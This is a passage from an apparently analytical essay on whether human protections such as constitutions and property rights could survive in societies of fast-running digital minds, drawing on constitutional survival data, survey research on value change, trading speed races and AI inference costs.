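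Norway was also the weaker party when it wrote its constitution in May 1814. Sweden's allies had promised Norway to Sweden as a reward for helping to defeat Napoleon, and Ginsburg and Melton judge that the Norwegian army would have lost a direct fight. In November the Norwegians accepted the Swedish king but kept their constitution, with amendments. It outlasted the union with Sweden, which ended in 1905, and is still in force.

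One probable reason is that the balance between the two countries changed so little. Sweden had between two and three times Norway's population at both the beginning and the end of the union, whereas the population of the United States grew tenfold in eighty years. Norway also kept its own parliament, and its people had a stake in the constitution because peasants held 37 of the 112 seats in the assembly that wrote it. Humans could also have a parliament and help draft a constitution, but their population could not grow as fast as a digital one that doubled every month.

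### Survivorship bias

Ginsburg and Melton found that of more than 900 constitutions written since 1789, only 14 had reached the age of 100. Somebody who looked only at the American, Norwegian and Dutch constitutions might conclude that a well-made constitution lasts for centuries. This would be survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted.

The 1.5% survival rate is too pessimistic, since most of the 900 constitutions were written too recently to have reached 100 years. A fairer measure is to follow every constitution from one early period. Of the 37 that countries wrote between 1789 and 1814, three (8%) lasted 100 years and two (5%) lasted 200. The sample is small, and a few unstable countries supplied much of it. By the end of 1814, France had written seven constitutions, and Haiti and the Netherlands five each.

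The 19-year figure also gives extra weight to unstable countries, because it counts each constitution separately. The Dominican Republic adds 29 short-lived constitutions to the count, and the United States adds one long-lived one. The constitution in force in a randomly chosen country on a randomly chosen day probably lasts more than 19 years in total. The 19-year figure describes a typical new constitution, so it is the relevant comparison for a protection that nobody has written yet.

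### Lifespans in digital time

If institutions aged only by subjective time, dividing their historical lifespans by *s* would show how long they would last on the human calendar.

| Human example | Life in human years | At *s* = 100 | At *s* = 1,000 | At *s* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux possession of the Black Hills under the 1868 treaty | 9 | 33 days | 3.3 days | 5 minutes |
| Average Latin American constitution in the 2007 study | 12.4 | 45 days | 4.5 days | 7 minutes |
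| Typical constitution | 19 | 69 days | 7 days | 10 minutes |
| Average Western European constitution in the 2007 study | 32 | 117 days | 12 days | 17 minutes |
| Swedish constitution of 1809 | 165 | 1.7 years | 60 days | 1.4 hours |
| United States Constitution, so far | 237 | 2.4 years | 87 days | 2 hours |

At *s* = 1,000, a digital equivalent of a typical constitution would last about a week, and an equivalent of the oldest one in the table would have lasted less than three months.

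### Two survival curves

A typical lifespan says little about how many institutions last much longer than usual. That depends on how the hazard changes with age. Suppose that half of all institutions end within 19 years. If the hazard is constant, at about 3.6% a year, the share still standing after *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/19)

This share halves every 19 years without end. A simple curve with a falling hazard and the same median is

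*S*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *t*/19)

Here the hazard at age *t* is 1/(19 + *t*) a year. It starts at 5.3% and falls to 2.6% by age 19 and 0.1% by age 1,000. The table also shows both kinds of curve with a median of 1,000 years.

| Age in subjective years | Calendar time at *s* = 1,000 | Constant hazard, median 19 | Falling hazard, median 19 | Constant hazard, median 1,000 | Falling hazard, median 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
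| 19 | 7 days | 50% | 50% | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 18 days | 16% | 28% | 97% | 95% |
| 200 | 73 days | 0.07% | 9% | 87% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 1 in 7 quadrillion | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| 50,000 | 50 years | effectively zero | 0.04% | 1 in 1 quadrillion | 2% |

The two curves with a median of 19 look similar for the first few decades, the period with the most data. After 1,000 subjective years, about 2% of institutions survive under the falling hazard and almost none under the constant hazard. In a world with hundreds of digital communities, a 2% survival rate would leave a few with their original protections after a calendar year.

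Real constitutions fall between the two curves at first. The 2007 estimate that 19% last 50 years is close to the constant curve, while the paper's other figure of 25% is nearer the falling one. The constant curve predicts that 3% last 100 years and the falling curve predicts 16%. Of the 37 constitutions written between 1789 and 1814, 8% lasted that long. The difference between the curves is much clearer at 200 years, when a constant hazard would leave 0.07% of the 37, or about 0.03 constitutions. The falling curve would leave about three, and the actual number is two.

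The historical hazard probably does fall with age, but nobody knows whether it keeps falling. No written national constitution has lasted 250 years. If 19% of constitutions reach age 50 and the risk then stays at the book's figure of 20 in 1,000 a year, about one in a billion would reach age 1,000. The falling curve's estimate of 2% assumes that the trend continues for centuries beyond the evidence.

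A falling hazard would also be little help to someone who needs to be nearly certain that her own protection will last. To have a 90% chance of lasting 50,000 subjective years, a protection would need a median life of 450,000 years on the falling curve, compared with about 330,000 under a constant hazard. The falling curve is slightly worse because it puts more of the risk near the start. It lets a few institutions last a very long time without making any particular new one safe.

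### Hardening and sorting

Old institutions might end less often than young ones for two reasons. Each institution may become more durable with age, as people get used to its rules and come to expect others to defend them. Fragile institutions may also end early, so the old ones are mostly those that were sturdy from the beginning.

The average hazard in a group of constitutions can fall a long way just because the fragile ones tend to fail first, even if none of them becomes safer. Suppose half the group has a fixed hazard of 10% a year and the other half has a fixed hazard of 1%. The average starts at 5.5%. After twenty years most of the fragile ones have gone, and the average among the rest is 2.3%. After fifty years it is 1.1%.

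The survival data alone cannot distinguish hardening, in which each institution's risk of failure falls with age, from sorting, in which fragile institutions fail first and leave the durable ones. The same falling curve would appear if identical institutions all had hazards that declined as 1/(19 + *t*), or if each institution had a constant hazard and those hazards followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/19. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions with different design features faced different risks from the start, which supports at least some sorting. They also give reasons to expect some hardening.

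What humans should do before digital politics speeds up depends on whether protections grow stronger with age or whether old ones have lasted only because the weak ones failed early. If protections grow stronger, a new one is worth great effort to defend through its fragile early period, which at *s* = 1,000 might last only a few calendar weeks. After that it would need less help. If weak protections simply fail early, defending one only postpones its failure. Humans would do better to try several designs in small digital communities, see which ones last, and give the successful design to the rest. But such trials would be an unacceptable risk if failure meant that people lost their homes or lives.

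An old human institution might be less reliable after a speed-up than its age suggests. Take a constitution that is already 200 years old when the society under it speeds up to *s* = 1,000. If the falling curve still applied, it would have an 18% chance of lasting the next calendar year, compared with 2% for a new one. Under the sorting explanation, though, those 200 years show only that it was sturdy in a human society, and digital minds might test it in other ways. Under the hardening explanation, its strength comes from the habits and loyalties of people who grew up with it, which new digital minds might not share.

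### What may not carry over

Elkins and colleagues trace most replacements of a constitution to a leader who wants more power than it allows. Whether the leader goes ahead depends on whether others will resist. A citizen who resists alone is likely to suffer for nothing, so each waits to see what the rest will do. A written constitution helps by giving everyone the same test of when the leader has gone too far.

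Digital minds might coordinate much more easily than humans. If most of a society's digital minds were copies of a few hundred people, as in Hanson's scenario, the copies of one person could predict one another well and act together. They could defend a constitution more effectively than a human population, or abandon it all at once. Human constitutions have mostly depended on large numbers of people who made up their minds separately, so their record may understate both how stable a digital society could be and how suddenly it could change.

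When a leader tries to take power, the citizens with the most to lose have usually been able to strike, demonstrate or refuse orders while the attempt is still under way. At *s* = 1,000, the attempt might be over before any human could join the resistance, and protections for humans would depend on digital minds being willing to enforce them.

The causes of failure may change too. In the historical data, war, coups, changes of leader and new constitutions in neighbouring countries all raised the risk. A digital state might have leaders who never died and neighbours in the same data centre, so some of these dangers could shrink while others grew. Elkins and colleagues argue that how flexible a constitution should be depends on how fast technology and other circumstances change. A design that suited nineteenth-century Norway may be a poor guide for a society that goes through 180 years of economic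 change in every calendar year.

The conversion from 19 years to seven days also assumes that how long a constitution lasts depends on subjective time. This cannot be tested against the historical record, because people's thinking, the succession of generations and outside events such as wars all advanced on the same calendar.

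## Whether values change with lived time, generations or events

The pace of political change might depend on individual experience, the replacement of generations, outside shocks such as wars and bad harvests, or the number of people exchanging ideas.

Running minds at *s* = 1,000 speeds up individual experience a thousandfold, but it has no fixed effect on generational turnover, outside events or the number of minds. Generations turn over faster only if minds retire or die sooner. A drought still arrives on the same date, and the number of minds depends on how much hardware there is. Caplan's calculation assumes that generations pass in subjective time, which would not happen if digital minds never retired or died.

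### How much adults change their minds

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, dropped the question. Support could have fallen because people changed their minds, or because supporters died and younger people replaced them. Replacement could hardly explain the whole decline, because many of the adults of 1972 were still alive.

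The sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, looked for lasting change in individuals. They used 183 items from the same survey, on which the same adults had answered three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. If a woman has changed her mind for good, her third answer should resemble her second more than her first. If she has a settled view and her answers merely wobble around it, the first two should predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey fitted this equation to each item:

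*y*₃ = *α* + *β*[*φy*₂ + (1 − *φ*)*y*₁]

Here *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ are a person's three answers, *α* is a constant and *β* measures how predictable the third answer is. A *φ* of 0.5 means views are settled, and a *φ* near 1 means changes last.

Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on about 40% of the items. On most items, less than 1% of people seemed to make a lasting change, and on no item did more than 5%. One item asked whether a woman pregnant by rape should be able to get a legal abortion, and 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all of these changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, should have kept the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 as the evidence of lasting change. This is probably an undercount, since some of the 129 would also have really changed their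 minds. If everyone with a lasting change kept the new answer and half of the others did, about 37 people made a lasting change, which is still only 1.6% of the sample.

Age made a clear difference on 22 items, and on 14 of those the lasting change was greater among people aged 30 or under. On some questions, including whether other people can be trusted, people over 30 showed no lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that public opinion on most questions about gender, family and race must change mainly because new generations replace old ones.

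Longer surveys show more change, though not much more. Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used panels that followed some people for decades. According to Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, he found lasting change on 297 of 428 items, but the average person moved only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. Edelmann and colleagues then pooled 609 items from seven surveys in five countries. They estimated that change during the survey accounted for a median of 9.4% of the lasting differences between people's answers, and a maximum of 26%. The rest existed when each survey began, so it includes any changes people had made earlier in adulthood.

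One of their American items asked whether government should do more to solve problems or leave them to private business, a question close to disputes over property. Change during the survey accounted for less than 1% of the lasting differences in people's answers. Their answers fluctuated a good deal, but around the same position.

### What moves adults when they do move

The exceptions in Kiley and Vaisey's data mostly involve events. Confidence in the executive branch had a *φ* of 0.95 in the panel during which the presidency changed hands, and 0.57 in one that fell entirely within the Obama years. Answers about people's own finances showed lasting change during a deep recession. All six items on gay rights also showed lasting change, at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions. American opinion on marijuana shifted considerably in those years too, but Kiley and Vaisey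 attribute most of that shift to generational replacement.

The method may understate the effect of events. If a shock moves everyone's answer by the same amount, the change is reflected in the constant *α*, not in *φ*. Errors in recording answers look like wobbles and also push *φ* towards 0.5.

Repeated interviews with the same people can separate individual change from generational replacement, but they are much worse at separating the effects of lived time from those of events, because everyone in a panel lives through the same years at the same speed. A respondent who changed her mind between 2008 and 2010 had lived two more years and had also seen a financial crisis. Much of the lasting change clusters around events, which suggests that time spent thinking does little by itself. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody has interviewed people who lived through those two years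 without the crisis.

### When a leading scientist dies

Replacement could also matter because the people who leave had influence over those who remain. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61. They compared 3,076 small research fields where these scientists had worked to 31,142 similar fields whose eminent scientists had survived.

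After a star's death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison fields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The total rose by about 5%, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The outsiders' gains grew over time and had made up for the collaborators' losses after five years. Many of the newcomers came from other fields, drew on different earlier work, and were unusually likely to write highly cited papers.

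Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used grants or journals to keep outsiders away. The prospect of challenging a star seems to have been enough to deter them, although a tight group of surviving collaborators could still discourage newcomers after the star's death. They also note that earlier studies gave little support to the idea that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. So a death can matter by changing who takes part in a field, even if the scientists already there are not stubborn.

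The effect is moderate and was measured in papers rather than political values. Fields also kept developing while their leading researchers were alive. But if something similar happens in politics, replacing a few dominant figures could matter more than replacing the same number of ordinary citizens, and a digital society whose founders never retired would lack one of the usual sources of new directions.

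### Rates that fall as the interval lengthens

Archaeologists can track cultural change over much longer periods than any survey covers. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) collected 573 rates of change in the dimensions of human-made objects, such as arrowheads, clay pipes and longhouses. The longer the interval between two measurements, the slower the measured rate. A dimension typically changed by 2.2% over one year, but by only about 42% over a thousand years.

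His fitted line implies that the logarithm of the change grows roughly as *T*^0.4, where *T* is the length of the interval. A steady trend would have an exponent of 1, and a random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go either way, would have 0.5. The table compares his line with what would happen if the one-year rate continued in one direction.

| Interval | Typical change on Perreault's line | Change if the one-year rate continued |
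|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 25 years | 8% | 73% |
| 100 years | 15% | 9 times the original size |
| 1,000 years | 42% | 3.5 billion times the original size |

Short-run rates of change are a bad guide to long-run change. An arrowhead five centimetres long that grew by 2.2% every year would reach nearly halfway to the Moon after a thousand years. Real arrowheads both grow and shrink, so many of the changes cancel out over a long interval, and they have to stay light enough to fly. Support for a law can also reverse, and it has to stay between 0 and 100%. If it moves by five percentage points in a year, it can't keep moving in the same direction at that rate for a thousand years, and part of the change may be gone by the next election.

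With Perreault's exponent of 0.4, a thousandfold speed-up would multiply the change in a calendar year by about 16 (1,000^0.4 ≈ 15.8), far less than 1,000. This is only an analogy, and Perreault says it is unclear whether his results extend to norms, institutions or political structures. He also warns that the archaeological record probably misses some of the fastest changes, because an abrupt change in objects can look like the arrival of a different people.

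Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues (2020) measured change in 17,094 American hit songs from 1960 to 2010, 2,210 car models, 2,203 novels and 170,577 clinical articles, according to Scientific American. They found that these had evolved at about the same rate as many animal populations. Cosmos' *Modern culture actually isn't evolving that quickly* quotes them attributing the lack of long-term change to "the action of some constraining force". Perreault, by contrast, found that culture changed faster than biology once he allowed for the length of the interval. Neither study supports the idea that culture keeps moving away from its starting point at its short-run speed.

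Reversals are less comforting for someone who depends on a protection. Suppose support for human property among digital minds swings around a stable average, and a legislature repeals the protection during a low point. Support may recover within a subjective decade, but by then the new owners may have spent the money. Her protection depends on the lowest point support reaches, and a society that goes through more subjective years has more low points. Perreault's finding is therefore a strong argument against multiplying the distance values move by 1,000, but a much weaker argument against multiplying the number of chances for an irreversible mistake.

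### How many minds exchange ideas

More people can have more ideas and pass them on to more listeners. The mathematical model in *Game-Changing Innovations*, like others before it, treats population size as a driver of cultural change. In the model, culture can also alter the conditions of its own evolution, so a long period of little change may end in an abrupt shift without any outside cause. But these are a model's assumptions and results, and they concern a society's tools and knowledge more than its view of property.

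A larger digital population need not contain many different points of view. If a billion ems were copies of a few hundred people, as in Hanson's scenario, most conversations would be between minds that already thought alike. Speed could partly substitute for numbers, since a fast mind can meet more people in a calendar year. The useful quantity is the number of exchanges that bring someone a new idea, which a headcount may badly overstate.

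### Minds that never die

A society whose minds never die and are never replaced has no generational turnover. If views on property change mainly through such turnover, such a society of digital minds at *s* = 1,000 could keep its founders' views much longer than a human society would, even in calendar time.

Individual experience would continue, and slow changes can add up. One calendar year at *s* = 1,000 contains 100 subjective decades. If undying minds moved 0.07 standard deviations per decade, as Lersch's panel members did, and always in the same direction, they would move 7 standard deviations in that year, further from the original average than any human is likely to be. If the direction varied randomly from decade to decade, the typical total would be only 0.7, because the total of random steps grows with the square root of their number. A mind that started at the average would typically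 end up further from it than about half of the original population. Over fifty calendar years, the total would be 350 standard deviations if the direction stayed the same and typically about 5 if it were random. If minds returned to a settled position after each disturbance, the total might stay small indefinitely.

Human surveys cannot show which of these is right, since nobody has lived for even two centuries. They also cannot show why people's values become more stable with age. If the cause is brain ageing, an emulation whose makers had removed ageing might stay as changeable as a twenty-year-old. But if people change less because they accumulate experience and commitments, minds that never die might become extremely resistant to change.

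### Minds with many successors

Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could lead to very large numbers of short lives, in which digital minds are mature from the start and never get old. A new human takes nine months to produce and many years to educate, but an owner can delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with a fully developed copy of the newest edition. The owner has a reason to do this if the newer edition earns more on the same hardware.

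AI companies already release new versions quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, with at least five versions in between, or about one every ten weeks. Versions stay in use for longer than that. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026, after 22 months. Turnover among digital minds could therefore range from several times a year to once every two years, depending on whether one counts from when a new version is released or when the old one is retired.

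These intervals are in calendar time. Training a new model takes chips, electricity and months of work, and a model that generates text faster is not replaced any sooner. At *s* = 1,000, a mind that served for ten calendar weeks would live through about 190 subjective years, far more than a human generation. A speed-up would shorten the interval only if fast minds also did most of the work of developing their successors, and even then training and testing would take time.

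A new edition of a model may not count as a generation. Human generations differ because they grow up in different circumstances, whereas a developer can train a new model towards the same values as the old one. The developer can also change those values deliberately, and more directly than any parent can change a child's. Human generations replace each other gradually, so grandparents, parents and children all vote in the same election. A company could replace every copy of a model in one night, which would be politically closer to a change of regime than to an ordinary change of generation. If the new edition had slightly less respect for human property, no older majority would remain to slow the change.

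### Shocks from the slow physical world

If outside events drive political change, many of them, such as earthquakes, metal shortages and the construction of rival data centres, will come no faster in calendar time in a digital society. At *s* = 1,000, a shock that comes once a calendar decade comes once in 10,000 subjective years, so most digital minds with a career of a subjective century would never see one. To a human outside, their politics would seem about as eventful as human politics does now.

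Yet several of the events that changed people's views in Kiley and Vaisey's surveys were not physical, such as a change of president and a change in what politicians said about gay marriage. Financial crises, too, consist partly of people losing confidence in one another's promises. Digital minds could have elections, scandals and crashes among themselves, at their own speed. Only events that depend on the physical world or on humans would stay slow. The bottleneck formula therefore still applies if its slow share is taken to be the share of politically important shocks that have to come from outside.

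The table applies Caplan's 0.5% risk per generation to a society at *s* = 1,000, counting generations differently in each row to show how much the choice matters. The row for outside shocks counts 25 calendar years of events as one generation.

| What moves politics | Generations in 50 calendar years | Chance of expropriation in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Lived time, at 25 subjective years per generation | 2,000 | 99.996% |
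| Replacement by a new edition every ten weeks | about 260 | 73% |
| Replacement every 22 months | 27 | 13% |
| Outside shocks at their present rate | 2 | 1% |
| Replacement, when no mind ever leaves | 0 | none after the founders |

Evidence from humans suggests that values change more through generational replacement and events than through lived time, so the first row looks too pessimistic for minds that nobody replaces. The evidence does not support the last row either, because founders who keep meeting, bargaining and quarrelling would create events of their own. The 0.5% is a guess about human-like generations, and the risk from a new edition of a model might be much higher or lower.

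### Observations that would separate the clocks

Digital communities would allow tests that are impossible with human societies. Suppose researchers start two identical communities, run one at *s* = 10 and the other at *s* = 1,000, replace no members, and give both the same news on the same calendar dates. If values change with lived time, the fast community's values should change more over a calendar month. If values change in response to outside events, both communities' values should change by about the same amount and at about the same dates. Large changes in the fast community between news items would suggest that events it had produced itself were the cause.

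Researchers would need to test the effect of replacing minds separately, with every mind running at the same speed. They could keep the original minds in one community and regularly replace them with new editions in another. To separate the effect of turnover from that of new training, they would have to give some of the new editions the old training and others new training. They could test the effect of numbers by dividing a large population into groups that cannot talk to one another, then comparing it with an equally large population whose members can all communicate. Experiments on norms among language-model agents are an early, much simpler version of this work.

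How attitudes change over time would be as informative as how much they change. Researchers could measure attitudes after 10, 100 and 1,000 subjective years. If attitudes drifted steadily, the total change would grow tenfold at each step. If they followed a random walk, it would grow about threefold, and if they were settled, it would hardly grow at all. Researchers should also record the lowest support for each protection during each period, since a community can return to its original attitudes after a year in which it would have voted to take everything.

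Human institutions could provide some evidence before digital ones exist. Judges serve for life on some constitutional courts and for a single term of nine or twelve years on others. If replacing judges drives legal change, courts with fixed terms should abandon their old rulings sooner, even when outside events are similar. The comparison would be rough because these countries differ in many other ways, but it would vary the length of a political generation without changing the speed of thought.

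## Whether competition selects for the fastest minds

A digital mind runs only as fast as someone is willing to pay for. Most of the calculations so far use a speed-up factor *s* of 1,000, but competition could push it well above that, or give many digital minds a reason to run slower.

The argument that competition selects for ever-faster minds starts from contests won by whoever arrives first, such as those for a patent, a contract or an unclaimed site beside a power station. Faster minds win more of these contests, earn more, and can spend the money on hardware to run faster still or make more copies of themselves. After enough rounds, they own most of the hardware and set the digital society's laws by agreement among themselves. Assadi points out that competition could also change what digital minds value. Halting competition later would not undo the change, because it would already have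 shaped the minds then choosing the future.

This only works if extra speed earns more than the same money would earn when spent on extra copies.

### What it costs to run a mind faster

In his blog post *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson bases his estimate of the cost of speeding up an em on how neurons differ from electronic circuits. Neurons are slow but work in vast numbers at once, while circuits are so much faster that one could imitate a great many neurons in turn. An engineer could double an em's speed by giving each circuit half as many neurons to imitate and buying twice as many circuits, which would about double the em's cost.

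Once every neuron has its own circuit, the work can't be divided further, so more speed requires better circuits. Hanson thinks that beyond about a million times human speed, each extra 1% of speed adds more than 1% to the cost, and that this percentage grows without limit as speed approaches a maximum of perhaps a billion times human speed. Shulman and Bostrom also expect costs to rise nearly in proportion to speed at first, and faster than speed near the limits of technology.

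If the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, an employer whose work divides easily can get it done at the same cost with one fast em or several slow ones. Even a slight advantage from finishing early would then favour the fast em, so proportional costs alone do little to limit speed.

Energy and heat do more. Hanson expects ems to use reversible hardware, which recovers most of the energy that ordinary chips waste, but recovers less of it when it runs faster. Suppose a step of computation takes time *t*, hardware rents for *r* per second, and energy and cooling cost *k*/*t* per step. The total cost of a step is

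*C* = *rt* + *k*/*t*

The cost per step is lowest when half of it goes to renting hardware and half to energy and cooling, which fits Hanson's estimate that ems would spend about the same amount on each. Running the circuits at twice the cheapest speed would raise the cost per step by 25%, and running them at ten times that speed would multiply it by about five. An owner who wanted a faster em would therefore do better to buy more circuits than to run the existing ones faster, as long as the work could be divided among them. But more circuits take up more room and produce more heat in total. Hanson thinks cooling pipes would fill about half the volume of an em city.

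Signal delay also limits speed. Ems at *s* = 1,000 can meet comfortably within a 15-kilometre radius, but an em that doubled its speed would halve that radius and might lose three-quarters of its potential colleagues and customers.

### Who would run fast and who would run slow

Hanson wrote *Fast Em Bosses* after disagreeing with a suggestion that sexual competition would make ems run as fast as physically possible. He thinks most ems would choose speeds that suit their work. An em that controls a machine needs reactions about as quick as the machine's movements, and one that often talks to humans would run near human speed. Ems who work together benefit from running at the same speed, so he expects speeds to form clumps, each about eight times faster than the one below. Two or three clumps would fit between human speed and *s* = 1,000.

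Managers would be among the fastest minds. A commenter on *Video Robin Hanson Uploads Economics 101* recounts an example from one of Hanson's talks. A company has 256 workers in teams of four, which at human speed need 64 team bosses, 16 managers above them, 4 vice-presidents and a chief executive. A single boss running about 21 times faster could do the work of the 21 people in the top three levels. If cost rises in proportion to speed, this boss would cost no more than they do, and nothing would get lost in messages between them. The commenter doubts parts of the talk, and a boss who is good at everything may be hard to find. Hanson accepts that one em doing many jobs would suit each of them less well, but thinks this is worth accepting where coordination matters most.

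Hanson also expects fast ems in races between rival projects and in important negotiations, where a quicker mind can out-think the other side. Ems would tend to rest faster than they work, to return to their tasks sooner. Bosses' time would be worth more, so fast ems would tend to be richer, and he expects ems that run at similar speeds to form social classes.

Retired ems would be at the slow end of the range. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an em running twice as fast as another needs about twice the computing power but the same amount of memory. An em at a thousandth of human speed therefore needs only a thousandth of the computing, but it still has to store all its memories. Slowing down saves less and less, and staying alive always costs at least as much as the storage.

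*Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, describes the earliest ems running at about human speed. Most then move quickly to a common speed of around 1,000 times human speed (somewhere between 250 and 4,000). After that, typical speeds may slowly fall, because cities grow with the economy and signals take longer to cross them. Hanson thinks the chance to deal with more people would make up for what ems lost by slowing down. On this account, extra speed becomes a handicap past a certain point, and competition selects for minds that suit a busy city.

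He nevertheless lists "overly fast ems" among the likely market failures of his scenario. Negotiation could produce this failure. If one of two negotiators doubles her speed, she may get a better deal at the other's expense. If the other then doubles his speed too, the deal goes back to what it was, but both now pay twice as much for hardware. Each has a reason to speed up regardless of what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither sped up.

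### The race for speed in share trading

Financial firms have already been through a race like this. When the price of a contract that tracks a share index jumps in Chicago, the prices of funds that track the same index should move too. For a moment, some traders' offers are still open at the old price, and whoever accepts one first makes a small, nearly certain profit at the expense of the trader who posted it. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied one such pair of assets in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. According to the Richmond Fed's summary, the median opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011 but stayed just as profitable.

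Competition has not shrunk the profit from being fastest, though economists would normally expect it to. Budish and colleagues attribute this to exchanges processing orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Even if every trader sees the news at the same instant and has identical equipment, one order has to be first, and the trader who sent it gets the money. Budish and colleagues would have exchanges process orders in batches instead.

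Suppose the prizes in a market are worth £100 million a year, and keeping up with the fastest firms costs £20 million a year. New firms have a reason to enter until there are five, each expecting to win £20 million. Together they spend the whole £100 million, which is wasted because it doesn't make the prizes any larger. If better equipment then makes every firm ten times faster, each firm's chances stay the same, but none can go back to its old machines and still win.

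Races between high-frequency trading firms were hard to count because ordinary market data shows only the winning orders. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015 that included the losing orders. They found 537 races a day for the average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, and these races made up about 22% of trading volume. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived second but was processed first because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

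The average race was worth about £2, but races across the world's stock markets were worth around $5 billion a year in total. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending them would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%. Electronic trading had made markets much cheaper to use, mostly in its early years, so automation was worth having even though much of the later speed was not. A comment from the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center to the American derivatives regulator argues that traders can always buy a little more speed, at a cost that rises towards infinity, so the efficient speed must be finite.

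This record supports part of the selection argument. Six firms won 82% of the races, and Aquilina and colleagues cite Swedish evidence that faster trading firms earn significantly more. But not everyone competed on speed. More than three-quarters of trading volume took place outside the races, and a pension fund had little reason to buy microwave links when the races cost it about £5 on a £100,000 trade. This market looks more like Hanson's picture of a few very fast minds among many slower ones than like a world where every mind runs at maximum speed.

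The fast firms also had some influence on the rules. A lobbyist for them called widespread profits of this kind "a myth", and regulators in several countries investigated high-speed trading without broadly agreeing on what to do. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) notes that firms' spending on speed in traditional markets is private. Outsiders may therefore not know who is racing, and a digital society that wanted to discourage racing might have the same difficulty.

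### What fast AI costs in 2026

AI companies now sell speed as a separate product. Anthropic's fast mode runs the same model up to 2.5 times faster. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that it cost six times the standard rate per token when it launched for Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* lists twice the standard rate for the later model, at $10 instead of $5 per million input tokens and $50 instead of $25 per million output tokens.

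Under Hanson's proportional rule, the price per token should not depend on speed, because it is a price per unit of thought. Fast Opus 4.8 writes 2.5 times as much in an hour as the standard version at twice the price per token, so each hour costs about five times as much. For the same money, a customer could run five standard copies, which together would write twice as much as the fast one. At the launch price, the same money would have bought fifteen copies, writing six times as much. Prices include profit, and the fast rate fell from six times the standard rate to twice in a few months, which suggests that physical limits explain only part of the premium.

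One of those limits is memory. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters, and it can share one reading among many users. A small model of 14 gigabytes on a chip that reads 2,039 gigabytes a second needs about 7 milliseconds per reading, so no single user can get more than about 145 tokens a second. Splitting the model over several chips shortens the reading, but the chips then have to combine their results hundreds of times per token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple formula for the time per token on *N* chips:

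time = 2*L*(√*N* − 1)*h* + *M*/(*NB*)

Here *L* is the number of times the chips combine results, and *h* is the delay for one message between chips, about a millionth of a second. *M* is the size of the model, and *B* is how fast one chip reads its memory. The table shows the formula's results for Llama 3 70B, a 140-gigabyte model from Meta, on Nvidia's H100 chips.

| Chips | Tokens a second for each user | Cost per token, compared with 2 chips |
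|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47 | 1 |
| 8 | 156 | 1.2 |
| 26 | 236 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 162 | 15 |

Increasing the number of chips from two to eight makes the model more than three times as fast and raises the cost per token by only 20%, so Hanson's rule nearly holds over that range. Beyond 26 chips, adding more makes the model slower. The formula leaves out a lot, but the fastest provider on ordinary chips in 2024 served this model at about 150 tokens a second. Cost is nearly proportional to speed only over a very narrow range compared with the factor of a million that Hanson expects for ems.

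Better hardware raises the limit. *LIMINAL* (2025) estimates that the best systems then available had a theoretical limit of about 750 tokens a second per user for a model nearly six times as large. Faster memory could raise that to between 1,500 and 2,800. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that some companies therefore build chips that keep the model in fast on-chip memory. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 also raises the limit fourfold on existing chips.

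### Whether buyers want speed or copies

Anthropic's *Fast mode*, a guide for programmers, recommends the faster service for live debugging and urgent deadlines, and the standard one for long, unattended tasks. The main reason to pay for speed seems to be that a person is waiting. If so, demand for speed could fall as AI systems do more of their work unattended.

Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Less LLM Serving*, measured how much total output a server loses by responding quickly. They ran simulated AI agents on eight chips and varied how promptly the system had to start each reply. The strictest setting cut output by 15% when the agents worked from short texts and by 60% when the texts were long. A setting close to ordinary practice cut output by about 20% for agents and 2% for human-style traffic. Lian and colleagues conclude that services should allow slower replies to agents.

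That suits an operator who wants as much work done as possible. Two companies whose agents are competing for the same customer would be in a different position, and some evidence suggests that speed would matter a great deal to them. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where AI assistants bought services from AI businesses, the assistants favoured whichever offer reached them first. This gave the first business to respond a 10- to 30-fold advantage, more than anything else the researchers measured. Even the model that spread its choices most widely took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

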